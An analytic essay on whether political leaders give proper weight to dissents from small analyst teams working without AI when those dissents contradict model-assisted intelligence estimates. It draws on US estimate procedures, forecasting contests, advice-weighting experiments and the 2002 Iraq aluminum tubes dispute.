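# Whether leaders heed human-only dissent against AI-assisted assessments

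## Unaided cells, model-assisted estimates and what it means to heed a dissent

Leaders who face a foreign crisis seldom see the facts for themselves. They rely on written intelligence assessments, in which analysts weigh reports from spies, satellites, intercepts and open sources and judge what is happening and what will probably happen next. Analysts often disagree, and intelligence services have long had ways of recording the disagreement so that a leader can take it into account. Analysts have begun to draft assessments with the help of large language models (AI systems that read and write text). If most of the analysts on a question rely on the same few models, they may agree because they share those models. One remedy is to keep a small group working without AI, so that somebody can still reach a different answer by a different route. But this does little good if the leader discounts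 the group's disagreement because it came late or was badly written.

In an invented case, a country moves its mobile missile launchers out of their bases one evening, and the leader of a neighbouring state wants to know whether an attack will follow within 48 hours. In the first hour she receives a four-page assessment with a clean summary, a map and a table of warning signs. Analysts wrote it with a language model, which sorted several hundred reports, proposed explanations and drafted the text, and senior officials then checked and approved it. They put the chance of an attack at 80 percent. In the third hour she receives a page and a half from six analysts who used no AI. They put the chance at 30 percent, because the launchers left without the vehicles that carry spare missiles, just as they had in an exercise two years earlier. The prose is cramped and one paragraph repeats another.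 By now the leader has held a meeting, spoken to an ally and begun to think an attack is likely.

The four-page assessment is a *model-assisted estimate*, meaning that a language model helped to research, reason through or draft it, and humans approved it. The six analysts are an *unaided cell*, a group that reaches and writes its judgment without using AI models. Their page and a half is a *dissent*, a recorded analytic judgment that contradicts the majority view on the same question. The *majority view* is the judgment that an estimate presents as its main finding, here the 80 percent.

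### How an estimate reaches a leader

The American system is the best example because much of it is public. Its fast route is the President's Daily Brief, which summarises intelligence on trouble spots and threats. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Gabbard moves production of President's Daily Brief from CIA* (2025), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the brief and presents it to the president, while CIA officers write much of the analysis.

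The slow and formal route is the *National Intelligence Estimate* (NIE), the joint assessment of the US intelligence agencies. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body of senior analysts within ODNI, runs the process. The council's *Iran* (2007), the public version of an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, describes the steps. A council officer circulates terms of reference that set the questions. One or more analysts write a draft, which the council criticises. Agency representatives then go through the text line by line and decide how much confidence they have in each main judgment. The agency heads review the result, and officials brief it to the president. This normally takes at least several months, but the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons took four weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress, describes the pressure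 during those weeks as intense.

An NIE opens with its *key judgments*, a few pages of main findings. A leader who reads only those pages may miss a disagreement recorded further in. *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* reports that the 2007 Iran estimate had three pages of key judgments and 140 pages of analysis. Key judgments can also go further than the evidence behind them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, the Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that most of the major key judgments in the 2002 Iraq estimate were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports.

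Dissents appear in the same document. US law requires NIEs to include agencies' alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", which leaves the council some discretion. Officials traditionally call these passages footnotes, though an agency may get a *dissent box*, a marked-off passage where it argues its view under its own name. After the Iraq estimate, the council committed to explaining differences among agencies and showing them in the key judgments. Some dissents in the 2007 estimate are brief. The majority judged that Iran could probably make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon at some time between 2010 and 2015. The Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), the State Department's intelligence office, thought this unlikely before 2013, and its view appears in one bracketed sentence.

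A dissent differs from the analysis of alternatives that American analysts are already asked to do. That analysis is one of nine tradecraft standards in the directive they have worked under since the reforms that followed the Iraq estimate. According to *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), an AI tool would have to offer a plausible rival explanation, state the assumptions behind it and explain why it was rejected to meet this standard. A language model may well manage that, but the people who wrote the majority view then also write the case against it, with the same tool and from the same reading of the reports. The unaided cell starts again from the reports and commits itself to an answer.

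Agencies cannot coordinate a document line by line in the first hour of a crisis, so an estimate that reaches the leader that fast has been through a much shorter check than an NIE. A dissent that takes two hours longer to write cannot be printed in a box on the estimate's front page. It has to be delivered separately, which means getting the leader's attention a second time.

### How far AI has entered analysis

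On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' platforms, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said, but it would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. He said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

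Reporters differ on what that last claim means. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report produced with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico's account, calls it fully autonomous. Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate a report, which leaves open what people did before and after. The plans for the coworkers are more definite, and Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* notes that humans stay in the process. These plans also matter more here because Ellis listed drafting key judgments among the coworkers' tasks, and those are the pages a hurried leader is most likely to read.

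The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has since gone further in tone. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) spoke on 30 June of the agency's "widespread adoption of AI" and said it would take smart risks and correct course as it went, since no approach is free of risk. He added that "only people can decide which path to follow". That promise covers decisions but is less reassuring about the judgments behind them, because a leader can make every decision herself and still take her picture of the world from a draft that a model shaped.

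Language models write in a confident, orderly way whether or not they are right, and McMahon notes that their output can look convincing while containing errors. A tired analyst with a deadline may accept it. Models also tend toward the most common reading of the evidence, so analysts who use them may drift toward mainstream interpretations and leave unusual ones unexplored. Fewer dissents would then arise, and those that did would face estimates that sound surer than they should. This worry rests on reasoning alone, without measurements of working analysts. Others in the profession fear delay more. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst at the agency, warns that without radical change the intelligence agencies could find themselves obsolete. Someone who shares that fear could fairly ask why a leader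 should wait two hours for a slower answer.

Part of the answer is that a leader can check very little. In the same journal, *ai and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing as Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them, because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles. When analysts in turn delegate some of the interpretation to a model, the leader is one step further from the evidence. Suppose five agencies tell her the same thing. If all five used the same model, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion, and counting it as five would be *correlation neglect*, the error of treating sources that share their mistakes as if they were independent. An unaided cell is useful largely because it is less likely to share the other agencies' mistakes.

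### Heeding, agreeing, reading and consulting for show

To *heed* a dissent is to give it the weight its evidence deserves, whether or not one agrees with it in the end. The leader in the invented crisis would heed the dissent and still reject it if she studied the cell's note, asked about the missing vehicles, learned that a second column carried them an hour later, and stayed at 80 percent. If she dropped to 30 percent because she disliked the official who signed the longer document, she would agree with the dissent without heeding it.

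The outcome of events also doesn't show whether a leader heeded an assessment. In late 1990, intelligence assessments predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators relied on these assessments and voted against the war, which ended quickly with few American losses. The senators gave the assessments a great deal of weight, but whether they gave them too much depends on what they could have known at the time. A former committee staffer quoted by the Congressional Research Service complained that nobody had given the senators information on American capabilities, including stealth aircraft.

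A leader can also read an assessment without heeding it. President George W. Bush clearly understood the 2007 Iran estimate, whose main finding was that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. He called the language "eye-popping", according to the CIA case study *2007 Iran Nuclear Intentions*, and he ordered the release of the key judgments. He also thought the estimate had a big impact, "and not a good one". None of this shows how far the estimate changed his own view of Iran.

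A leader who consults for show is harder to spot from outside, because a dissent can become well known without anyone having weighed it. She asks for the dissent, thanks its writers, perhaps mentions it in public, and uses it only where it suits a decision already made. Senior intelligence officials who reviewed the Iraq failure in 2004 wrote that National Intelligence Estimates had, with few exceptions, carried little weight in policy deliberations, "although customers have often used them to promote their own agendas". The Congressional Research Service reports a related fear that people in public debate would pick whichever of the main and alternate views they liked.

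### Where a dissent can fail

For a dissent from analysts to affect a leader's decision, someone must deliver it, and the leader must read it, weigh it and act on the result.

Delivery can fail for mundane reasons. In 2025, during a feud between the CIA and ODNI, the CIA stopped publishing the NIC's reports on a distribution service it controls, according to several people cited in *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI*, a Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah. A US official attributed this to a "processing issue" that lasted a few hours. Those were joint reports, not dissents, but the cell in the invented crisis has only a few hours, so a similar delay could make its dissent arrive too late.

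Analysts can also withhold a judgment before writing it down. Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with White House views, for fear of retaliation, according to NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, from November 2026. The same story reports that the CIA had stopped co-authoring NIC assessments and that none had focused on the war in Iran, though ODNI says output has stayed close to its historic trend. In the version excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, an intelligence official says CIA officers have begun to co-author some assessments again in recent months. Agencies have to set out their differences side by side in joint assessments, so fewer of them would mean fewer places for a dissent to appear.

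It is hard to document that a leader failed to read a dissent, because a skipped page leaves no trace. The 2007 estimate, with three pages of key judgments and a 140-page full text, suggests how this could happen. An agency's objection on page 90 would be formally delivered, but a president who stopped after the key judgments would not see it. In a crisis, the objection might be in a second attachment that an aide plans to bring up after the meeting.

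At the weighing stage, the leader knows the judgment but gives it too little weight. In March 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that the intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When reporters raised this in June, President Trump answered, "I don't care what she said." O'Neill (2025), a retired CIA executive, stresses in the opinion column *Israel-Iran war exposes danger of Trump valuing loyalty over intelligence* that officials had presented no new intelligence in the weeks after her testimony. A remark to reporters is weak evidence of what a president weighed in private, and Trump was dismissing the majority view rather than a dissent. Still, a leader who can dismiss the agencies' joint judgment can also dismiss a cell of six analysts.

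The last failure comes when a leader changes her mind and nothing else changes. Suppose the cell's note lowers the leader's estimate of an attack in the invented crisis from 80 percent to 40, but nobody reconsiders the order she gave her air force in the second hour to prepare a first strike. If she had ordered only a defensive alert, it could be right to leave it in place, since a 40 percent chance of attack justifies an alert. The dissent fails at this stage only if the standing order rests on a belief she no longer holds.

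### Measuring the weight of advice

Psychologists who study how people use advice have a simple measure for the weighing stage. They ask a person for an estimate, show the person an adviser's estimate, and ask again. The *weight of advice* is how far the person moved, as a share of the gap between the two:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The leader begins at 80 percent and the cell advises 30. If she ends at 70, the weight she gave the advice is (70 − 80) ÷ (30 − 80), or −10 ÷ −50, which is 0.2. She has moved a fifth of the way toward the cell's estimate. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 1 that she adopted it fully, and 0.5 that she split the difference at 55.

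We cannot tell from the 0.2 alone whether she heeded the cell. If the cell's evidence was weak, or if she already knew about the missing vehicles, moving a fifth of the way may be too much. If the evidence justified moving halfway, she underweighted the dissent by 0.3. So the measure needs a benchmark for how much weight the dissent deserved.

The order in which the documents arrive can also matter a great deal under this formula. Suppose the leader adopts the first document's estimate as her own and gives the later one a weight of 0.2. If the model-assisted estimate comes first, she ends at 70 percent. If the cell's note comes first, she starts at 30, moves a fifth of the way toward the model's 80 and ends at 40. The same two documents lead her to answers 30 points apart. A cell that works more slowly than a model will nearly always deliver its note second and so have less influence on her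 estimate.

The formula cannot capture some dissents. In the 2007 estimate, the Department of Energy and the NIC agreed with the other agencies that Iran had stopped certain weapons work, but had only moderate confidence that this meant a halt to the entire programme. The agencies disagreed about how far to trust the finding, so a leader could fully accept the dissent without changing any number.

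### The argument under test

The case for expecting leaders to underweight an unaided cell has three premises.

1. Leaders often ignore lone dissents even when humans wrote everything on the table.
2. Advice gains weight with its readers by coming from a machine.
3. Readers mistake polish for accuracy.

Therefore an unaided cell's dissent against a model-assisted estimate would get less weight than it deserves.

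Each premise can be true in a form too weak to support the conclusion. The usual example of an ignored dissent is the 2002 dispute over aluminum tubes, which most agencies thought were parts for an Iraqi uranium enrichment effort. But a dissent can be outvoted without being ignored, and many lone dissents are wrong. The premise needs cases in which the leader gave a dissent less weight than its evidence warranted at the time.

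The evidence for the claim about machines is mixed. Experiments have found both *automation bias*, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting a machine's output when its accuracy warrants relying on it, each under some conditions. The leader may also not think of the estimate as a machine's work, because officials approved it and it comes under their names. Any extra trust in the machine may have had its effect earlier, among the analysts who accepted the draft, and the leader would then be deferring to people who had themselves deferred to a model.

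Polish would influence readers through *fluency*, the ease with which a text is read and understood, which they may take as a sign that it is true. This affects the cell only while its notes read worse than the estimates they dispute. If the crisis left time, an editor could remove much of that difference in twenty minutes, but the cell would still be outnumbered.

Even if all three premises are accepted, the conclusion is a forecast about a combination that has hardly been tried. A leader might treat a note marked as the work of people who used no AI as a curiosity, or it might be the one page she reads carefully because it is the only one of its kind. No published experiment appears to have presented leaders with an unaided dissent against a model-assisted estimate. The available evidence comes from older estimates, in which humans wrote both the estimate and the dissent, and from experiments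 on advice, whose subjects were mostly not leaders and were not facing a crisis.

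## How much weight a lone dissent deserves

A leader may be right to give a dissent little weight. The weight it deserves depends on how accurate the cell working without AI is and how much its mistakes differ from everyone else's.

### Forecasters with and without AI

The best recent evidence on accuracy comes from forecasting contests, where people and AI systems make numerical predictions that are scored later. The human standard is usually the *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record in such contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its running test, which means only that the test could not separate the two. Some of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices, which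 suit a machine that can look up a lot of data. Others come from prediction sites and often need judgment about a one-off event. The top system, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the second kind too. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

The forecasting site Metaculus made a more direct comparison between January and April 2026. It separately pooled the forecasts of ten professionals and those of the leading bots on the same 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score favours the humans, the bots scored −1.25, a gap small enough to be chance. They had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

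On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth. The contest is open, so the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. That may explain why the bots did better there than against the professionals in spring, although bots also improve within a few months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written shortly before that win by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms, likened such tournament results to exhibition matches.

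The humans in these contests are poor stand-ins for an unaided cell. The Hindustan Times notes that human forecasters already use AI for much of their research, so a "human" score from 2026 may well be an assisted one. Superforecasters can also take a week to produce a forecast, while the cell has three hours. Both differences suggest that the cell would do worse than the human scores imply.

The evidence on people who work with a model is older and mixed. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a November 2023 experiment in which 991 online participants answered six forecasting questions with access to a chatbot. Those with an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, made errors 24 to 28 percent smaller than a control group's. The control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts, so the study did not test unaided people. An assistant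 told to be overconfident helped about as much as one told to forecast well, but that result depended on one question with extreme answers. Without that question, the assistant told to forecast well cut errors by 41 percent and the overconfident one by 29 percent.

Stock analysts are closer to intelligence analysts, since they digest many documents against a deadline and publish a judgment. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared how reports citing FactSet and reports relying on other platforms changed after FactSet, a data company, added a language-model tool to its platform in December 2023. The FactSet reports used 26 percent more information sources and came out faster, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts'. The loss came mainly from analysts with complex portfolios, small teams or several forecasts to revise on the same day. A statistical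 model working from the same inputs did not get worse, which suggests that the information was sound but the analysts could not absorb it all. The evidence is indirect because the researchers could see who cited FactSet but not who used the AI tool. It still bears on an analyst in the first hour of a crisis, who has several hundred reports to get through and little time to check the model's output.

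### How far a contest resembles a crisis

Contest questions, such as one on Metaculus about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, have clear answers that arrive within weeks or months. In the invented crisis, the leader has only hours to decide, much of the material is secret, and the neighbouring state may be trying to mislead her. Contest forecasters seldom have to judge evidence staged to fool them, such as dummy launchers or a forged photograph.

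There is little reason to think people are especially good at spotting AI-generated fakes. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, who tested a short training course on US government intelligence analysts in 2024, note that people can tell AI-generated images from real ones better than chance, but not well enough for many operational needs.

A leader also asks conditional questions, such as whether the launchers will fire if she puts her air force on alert, and how the answer changes if she does nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute said the systems had probably improved since but were still worse than top superforecasters.

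*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on 11 turning points in the first days of the 2026 Middle East conflict, which began after the models' training data ended. At each point, the models saw only news published up to then and were asked what would follow. They reasoned well about economics and logistics but less consistently about political signals among many actors. They tended at first to expect the conflict to be contained quickly, then moved away from that view as it continued. A human-only cell that disagreed with such a model in the first days, particularly on the politics, might have been right. But the study did not test human analysts on the same questions, and they also do worse when information is scarce.

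Based on the contests, a hurried cell without AI is probably less accurate than a good model-assisted estimate, though the gap in a crisis could be smaller or larger than in a tournament. Judgments about how much weight the cell's dissent deserves should start from that assumption.

### Why a rougher source still counts

A less accurate source is worth listening to if it goes wrong on different occasions from the others. Averaging two estimates cancels part of the error when they err independently, because one will sometimes be too high while the other is too low, but it cancels very little when they share their errors.

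A stylised example gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose five agencies each produce a model-assisted estimate. Each has an *error variance* of 1, meaning that its average squared distance from the truth is 1 in some unit. Because the agencies all used the same model, the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. If the errors were independent, averaging the five would cut the variance to a fifth, or 0.2. With the correlation it is

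(1 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 5 = 0.84

so the four extra agencies have hardly improved on the first. The unaided cell's estimate is twice as bad as any one of these, with an error variance of 2, but its errors are independent. The most accurate average of two independent estimates weights each in inverse proportion to its variance, which gives the cell

0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 2) = 0.296

or about 30 percent of the weight. A reader who takes the five agencies as independent puts 0.2 where 0.84 should be. She gets 0.2 ÷ 2.2, and gives the cell about 9 percent.

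The correct weights reduce the error variance of the combined estimate from 0.84 to 0.59, whereas hers reduce it only to 0.71. She will also believe the variance is about 0.18, which will make her far too confident in her answer. More agencies would make the mistake larger. With fifty assisted estimates, the cell would still deserve 29 percent of the weight, but a reader who counted them all as independent would give it 1 percent.

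### From weights to a decision

Suppose the five agencies put the chance of an attack at 85 percent on average, the cell puts it at 30, and the leader has decided to mobilise her army once the chance reaches 75 percent. One convenient way to average probabilities is to convert them to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. This makes 85 percent 1.73 and 30 percent −0.85. With 29.6 percent of the weight on the dissent, the average is 0.97, or about 73 percent. With 9 percent of the weight, it is 1.50, or about 82 percent. After reading the same six documents, she would therefore mobilise if she used the mistaken 9 percent weight but hold back if she used the correct one.

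The result assumes that the error variances apply to the log-odds, that no source leans consistently in one direction, and that the leader knows the variances and correlations. It also assumes that both groups have read the same reports, so their estimates are two noisy readings of the same evidence. If the cell had its own evidence, such as a report from a spy the agencies had never heard from, averaging would be the wrong method, and she should ask what that report adds. The weighting mistake changes her decision only because the 75 percent threshold falls between the two answers. With a threshold of 60 or 90 percent, she would make the same decision either way.

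The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The percentages in the last column come from the same 85 and 30 percent views.

| Change to the example | Weight the dissent deserves | Combined chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 73% |
| Cell as accurate as one agency (variance 1) | 46% | 64% |
| Cell much worse (variance 4) | 17% | 78% |
| Cell worse still (variance 8) | 10% | 82% |
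| Cell's errors correlate at 0.3 with each agency's | 21% | 77% |
| Cell's errors correlate at 0.5 with each agency's | 9% | 82% |
| Agencies' errors correlate at only 0.3 with one another | 18% | 78% |

The dissent needs about a quarter of the weight to bring the leader below her threshold, and fairly small changes would leave it with less. It falls short once the cell's error variance passes about 2.6, or once its errors correlate with each agency's at about 0.2. If that correlation is 0.5, the reader who treats all six documents as independent still gives the dissent 9 percent, which happens to be almost exactly right. At about 0.6, the cell deserves no weight, because its assessment is just a noisier version of the information the leader already has.

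The cell and the agencies very likely share some errors, because their analysts trained in the same profession and read the same intercepts. A lying source or dummy launchers could fool them all. Working without a model protects the cell only from errors that come from the model, such as a summary that dropped the line about the missing vehicles. That protection matters most when an opponent has planted text to mislead the model.

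The 0.8 correlation among the agencies is also invented, and measured evidence does not clearly support one that high. Schoenegger and colleagues expected their chatbots to make people's forecasts more alike and so make the group's average less accurate, but the data did not consistently show this. However, their participants could use the chatbot as little as they liked, while an agency whose model sorts the reports and drafts the text depends on that model much more. In the example, the dissent changes the decision only if the correlation between the agencies' errors is above roughly 0.57.

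The bots in the spring contest provide a little more evidence. Metaculus found that the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, that pools of two to ten bots scored around −2, and that larger pools did worse. It attributes the decline to weaker bots joining the pool, and the differences among small pools are within the noise, but pooling still stopped helping quickly. The designer of the best-placed open-source bot kept one model in his mix because its errors correlated little with the others'. An unaided cell serves the same purpose but costs much more.

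### Counting one source five times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people notice when several sources repeat one another. They asked subjects to guess how many items an imaginary container held and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced a noisy estimate. One group saw the four estimates directly, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0, whose average of 7.75 is the best guess. Another group saw A's 12 and then the average of A's estimate with each of the others, so they read 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the other three. But a subject who simply averages the four reports gets 9.88, because all four include A's 12.

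Many subjects took the overlapping reports largely at face value. In their appendix, Enke and Zimmermann score each subject from 0, for no neglect of the overlap, to 1, for taking the reports at face value. The median was 0.68 among those who saw the overlapping reports and 0.05 among those who saw the plain numbers. With higher pay, the median for overlapping reports was still 0.65. Most subjects either saw through the repetition or missed it almost completely, and those who saw through it tended to have stronger cognitive skills. A leader with the same habits would therefore probably end up near either 73 or 82 percent.

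The median error fell to 0 when the researchers cut the problem to two reports. When the same people saw both the overlapping and the plain versions, the vast majority answered correctly. They could already do the arithmetic but had not noticed that they needed to, which is encouraging for anyone who designs briefings. But the instructions told subjects exactly which computer fed which report, and they had to pass a test on this before starting. A leader sees five agency names on five documents, which may not show that one model sorted the reports for all of them.

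### Discounting a view far from one's own

People also give too little weight to advice because it is not their own. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them another student's guess for each and let them revise. Since the advisers were students like themselves, weighting both guesses equally would have been sensible. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. Revising made their answers more accurate, but not as accurate as they could have been. Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's. In line with this, students who knew more history discounted the advice more.

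In the worked example, suppose the leader has adopted the agencies' 85 percent as her own view and gives the cell's 30 percent the average weight of 0.27. She ends at about 74 percent if she averages in log-odds, or 70 percent if she averages in percentage points, and both are below her threshold. The cell's estimate is rougher than the agencies' and deserves a weight of only about 0.30, so ordinary discounting would bring her close to the right answer.

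Other findings suggest that the leader would give the dissent a weight lower than 0.27. Yaniv varied how far the advice lay from the student's own estimate. According to *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, near advice got the most weight and far advice the least. A dissent at 30 percent is far from 85 percent. The same paper describes later work in which people with several advisers seemed to follow an egocentric trimming strategy, setting aside the opinions furthest from their own. A leader who did this after coming to share the agencies' view would set aside the cell's opinion.

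The number of agencies behind an estimate may matter less than correlation neglect alone would suggest, at least to a leader who has a firm view of her own. Yaniv et al. (2012) note that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them, so five agencies would not sway a leader who started out doubting that an attack was coming much more than two would. The danger is greatest for a leader who starts with no view, adopts the agencies' estimate as her own and then defends it against the cell.

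In a crisis, the cell's dissent could also get more weight than the advice in these experiments did. Yaniv's students saw only a number from each adviser, while the cell sends its reasons along with its 30 percent. If people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, a page about the missing vehicles should count for more than a bare figure.

A leader who formed no view until she had all six documents would be in a better position. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* reports that people combine other people's estimates accurately when their own is not among them, and even allow for differences in the advisers' ability. The leader could then give the cell close to its 30 percent, provided someone had told her that the five agencies used the same model.

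## The aluminum tubes dissent of 2002

The students in Yaniv's experiment discounted advice given as a bare number. The officials who disputed the purpose of Iraq's aluminum tubes gave detailed reasons, and some of them knew more about the subject than anyone on the other side. They had nearly two years to persuade the US government before it invaded Iraq in March 2003, but the majority view prevailed. Two agencies rejected the tubes as evidence, but only one of them also rejected the majority's conclusion, which complicates the case as an example of ignored dissent.

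### Rotors or rockets

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium for a reactor or a bomb by spinning uranium gas inside a tube called a rotor. The heavier gas drifts toward the wall, and engineers draw off the lighter gas, which is richer in the kind of uranium a weapon needs. Each machine does very little enrichment, so a weapons programme needs thousands of them. A good rotor has thin walls and is strong enough to survive the speed and wide enough to let the gas flow.

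In early 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 aluminum tubes from Hong Kong, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a New York Times investigation by Barstow, Broad and Gerth (2004). The alloy, 7075-T6, is hard enough for a centrifuge rotor, and international rules barred Iraq from importing it in certain sizes. A CIA analyst identified only as Joe, an engineer who had tested and run centrifuges, concluded that the tubes were rotors. On 10 April 2001 the CIA, relying mainly on his analysis, told senior officials in a report that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program".

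The Department of Energy, which builds centrifuges and runs the US nuclear weapons complex, objected the next day. Its specialists thought the tubes too narrow, too heavy and too long for centrifuges. Within a month they had identified another use for the tubes, as the bodies of small artillery rockets. In 1996 international inspectors had examined tubes that Iraq used for such rockets. Those tubes were made of the same alloy as the new ones and had the same dimensions, 900 millimetres long and 81 across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick.

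Joe and his colleagues answered that the tubes also matched a rotor that a German scientist, Gernot Zippe, had designed in the 1950s. Levi (2004) recounts in *Technical Difficulties* that in August 2001 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave the wall thickness of Zippe's rotor as 2.8 millimetres. Energy's specialists asked Zippe, which Joe had not done, and learned that his walls were never thicker than 1.1 millimetres. Iraq's tubes were three times as thick. The National Intelligence Estimate still used the wrong figures in October 2002. For length and thickness, its drafters also cited a centrifuge of the 1940s, the Beams design, which nobody had run beyond a pilot plant. Levi compares this to deciding that something with a child's weight and an adult's height must be a person.

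The CIA had a better argument than this. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a commission the president appointed, explains that aluminum-rotor machines were the only ones Iraq had built without extensive foreign help, so it might build what it could rather than what worked best. The Energy Department expected Iraq to return to the more advanced design that German engineers had helped it with before the 1991 Gulf War. Oak Ridge, one of the department's laboratories, found that the tubes could enrich uranium, but Iraq's earlier prototype had been four to five times as effective. With the tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one weapon a year, and it had never made more than a dozen prototypes. Every agency eventually agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors, but they disagreed about whether it intended to.

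On whether the tubes could be rocket bodies, the majority relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, which judged this highly unlikely. Its analysts had compared the tubes with two American rockets. They later told investigators that they did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. The center's verdict made CIA analysts more confident in their own view. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency declined because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

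The tubes' precision was harder to explain, because Iraq had asked for finer tolerances than the CIA thought a cheap rocket needed. The Energy Department replied that inexperienced engineers who copy a foreign design often ask for more precision than they need, and that Iraq's earlier centrifuges had required even tighter tolerances. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that the tubes were for rockets and found no sign of centrifuge work after 1991. But it also learned that Iraq had accepted rougher, locally made tubes for the same rockets shortly before the war, so the CIA was right to find the order odd.

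Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and analysts at the CIA and the Army center called this a cover story. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the claim should not have changed anyone's assessment, but some analysts counted it as support for the centrifuge theory.

The WMD Commission concluded that the critical facts were "known or knowable" and that an even-handed reading of them favoured rockets. That judgment was easier to make once the answer was known. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had examined the Iraqi rocket tubes in 1996, sided with Energy before the war on much the same grounds. The dissent on the tubes therefore deserved at least as much weight as the majority view.

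### One dissent or two

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on the use of force, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. According to the commission, the agencies divided differently on each of two questions when they met to settle the text.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | Yes |
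| National Security Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Probably not | Yes |
| INR | Probably not | The evidence was inadequate |

Energy set the tubes aside and relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to reassemble nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The other agencies gave the uranium reports little weight, and in 2003 the CIA withdrew three of them because they rested on forged documents. The Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), a secret note on the tubes dated 13 September, already combined the two views, so Energy's position was not a last-minute concession.

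Energy and the CIA thus agreed on the conclusion while each doubted much of the other's evidence for it. A reader who trusted each agency's doubts would have dropped the tubes because of Energy and the uranium because of nearly everyone else. The remaining evidence would have been some purchases, staff moves and building work, all of which had possible innocent explanations. The WMD Commission judged that this remainder was not a persuasive case, which is roughly what INR thought at the time. INR was outvoted by five agencies to one in the table, but the agencies' combined doubts supported its view.

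The opening paragraph of the declassified key judgments, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), refers readers to INR's view. Energy's dissent is a single sentence in parentheses after the majority's paragraph on the tubes. INR's dissent takes up two paragraphs at the end of the key judgments, and an annex has more, including INR's view that the African uranium claims were "highly dubious". Barstow and colleagues write that the drafters put the dissents in a ten-page annex, but a reader who finished the key judgments would have seen both.

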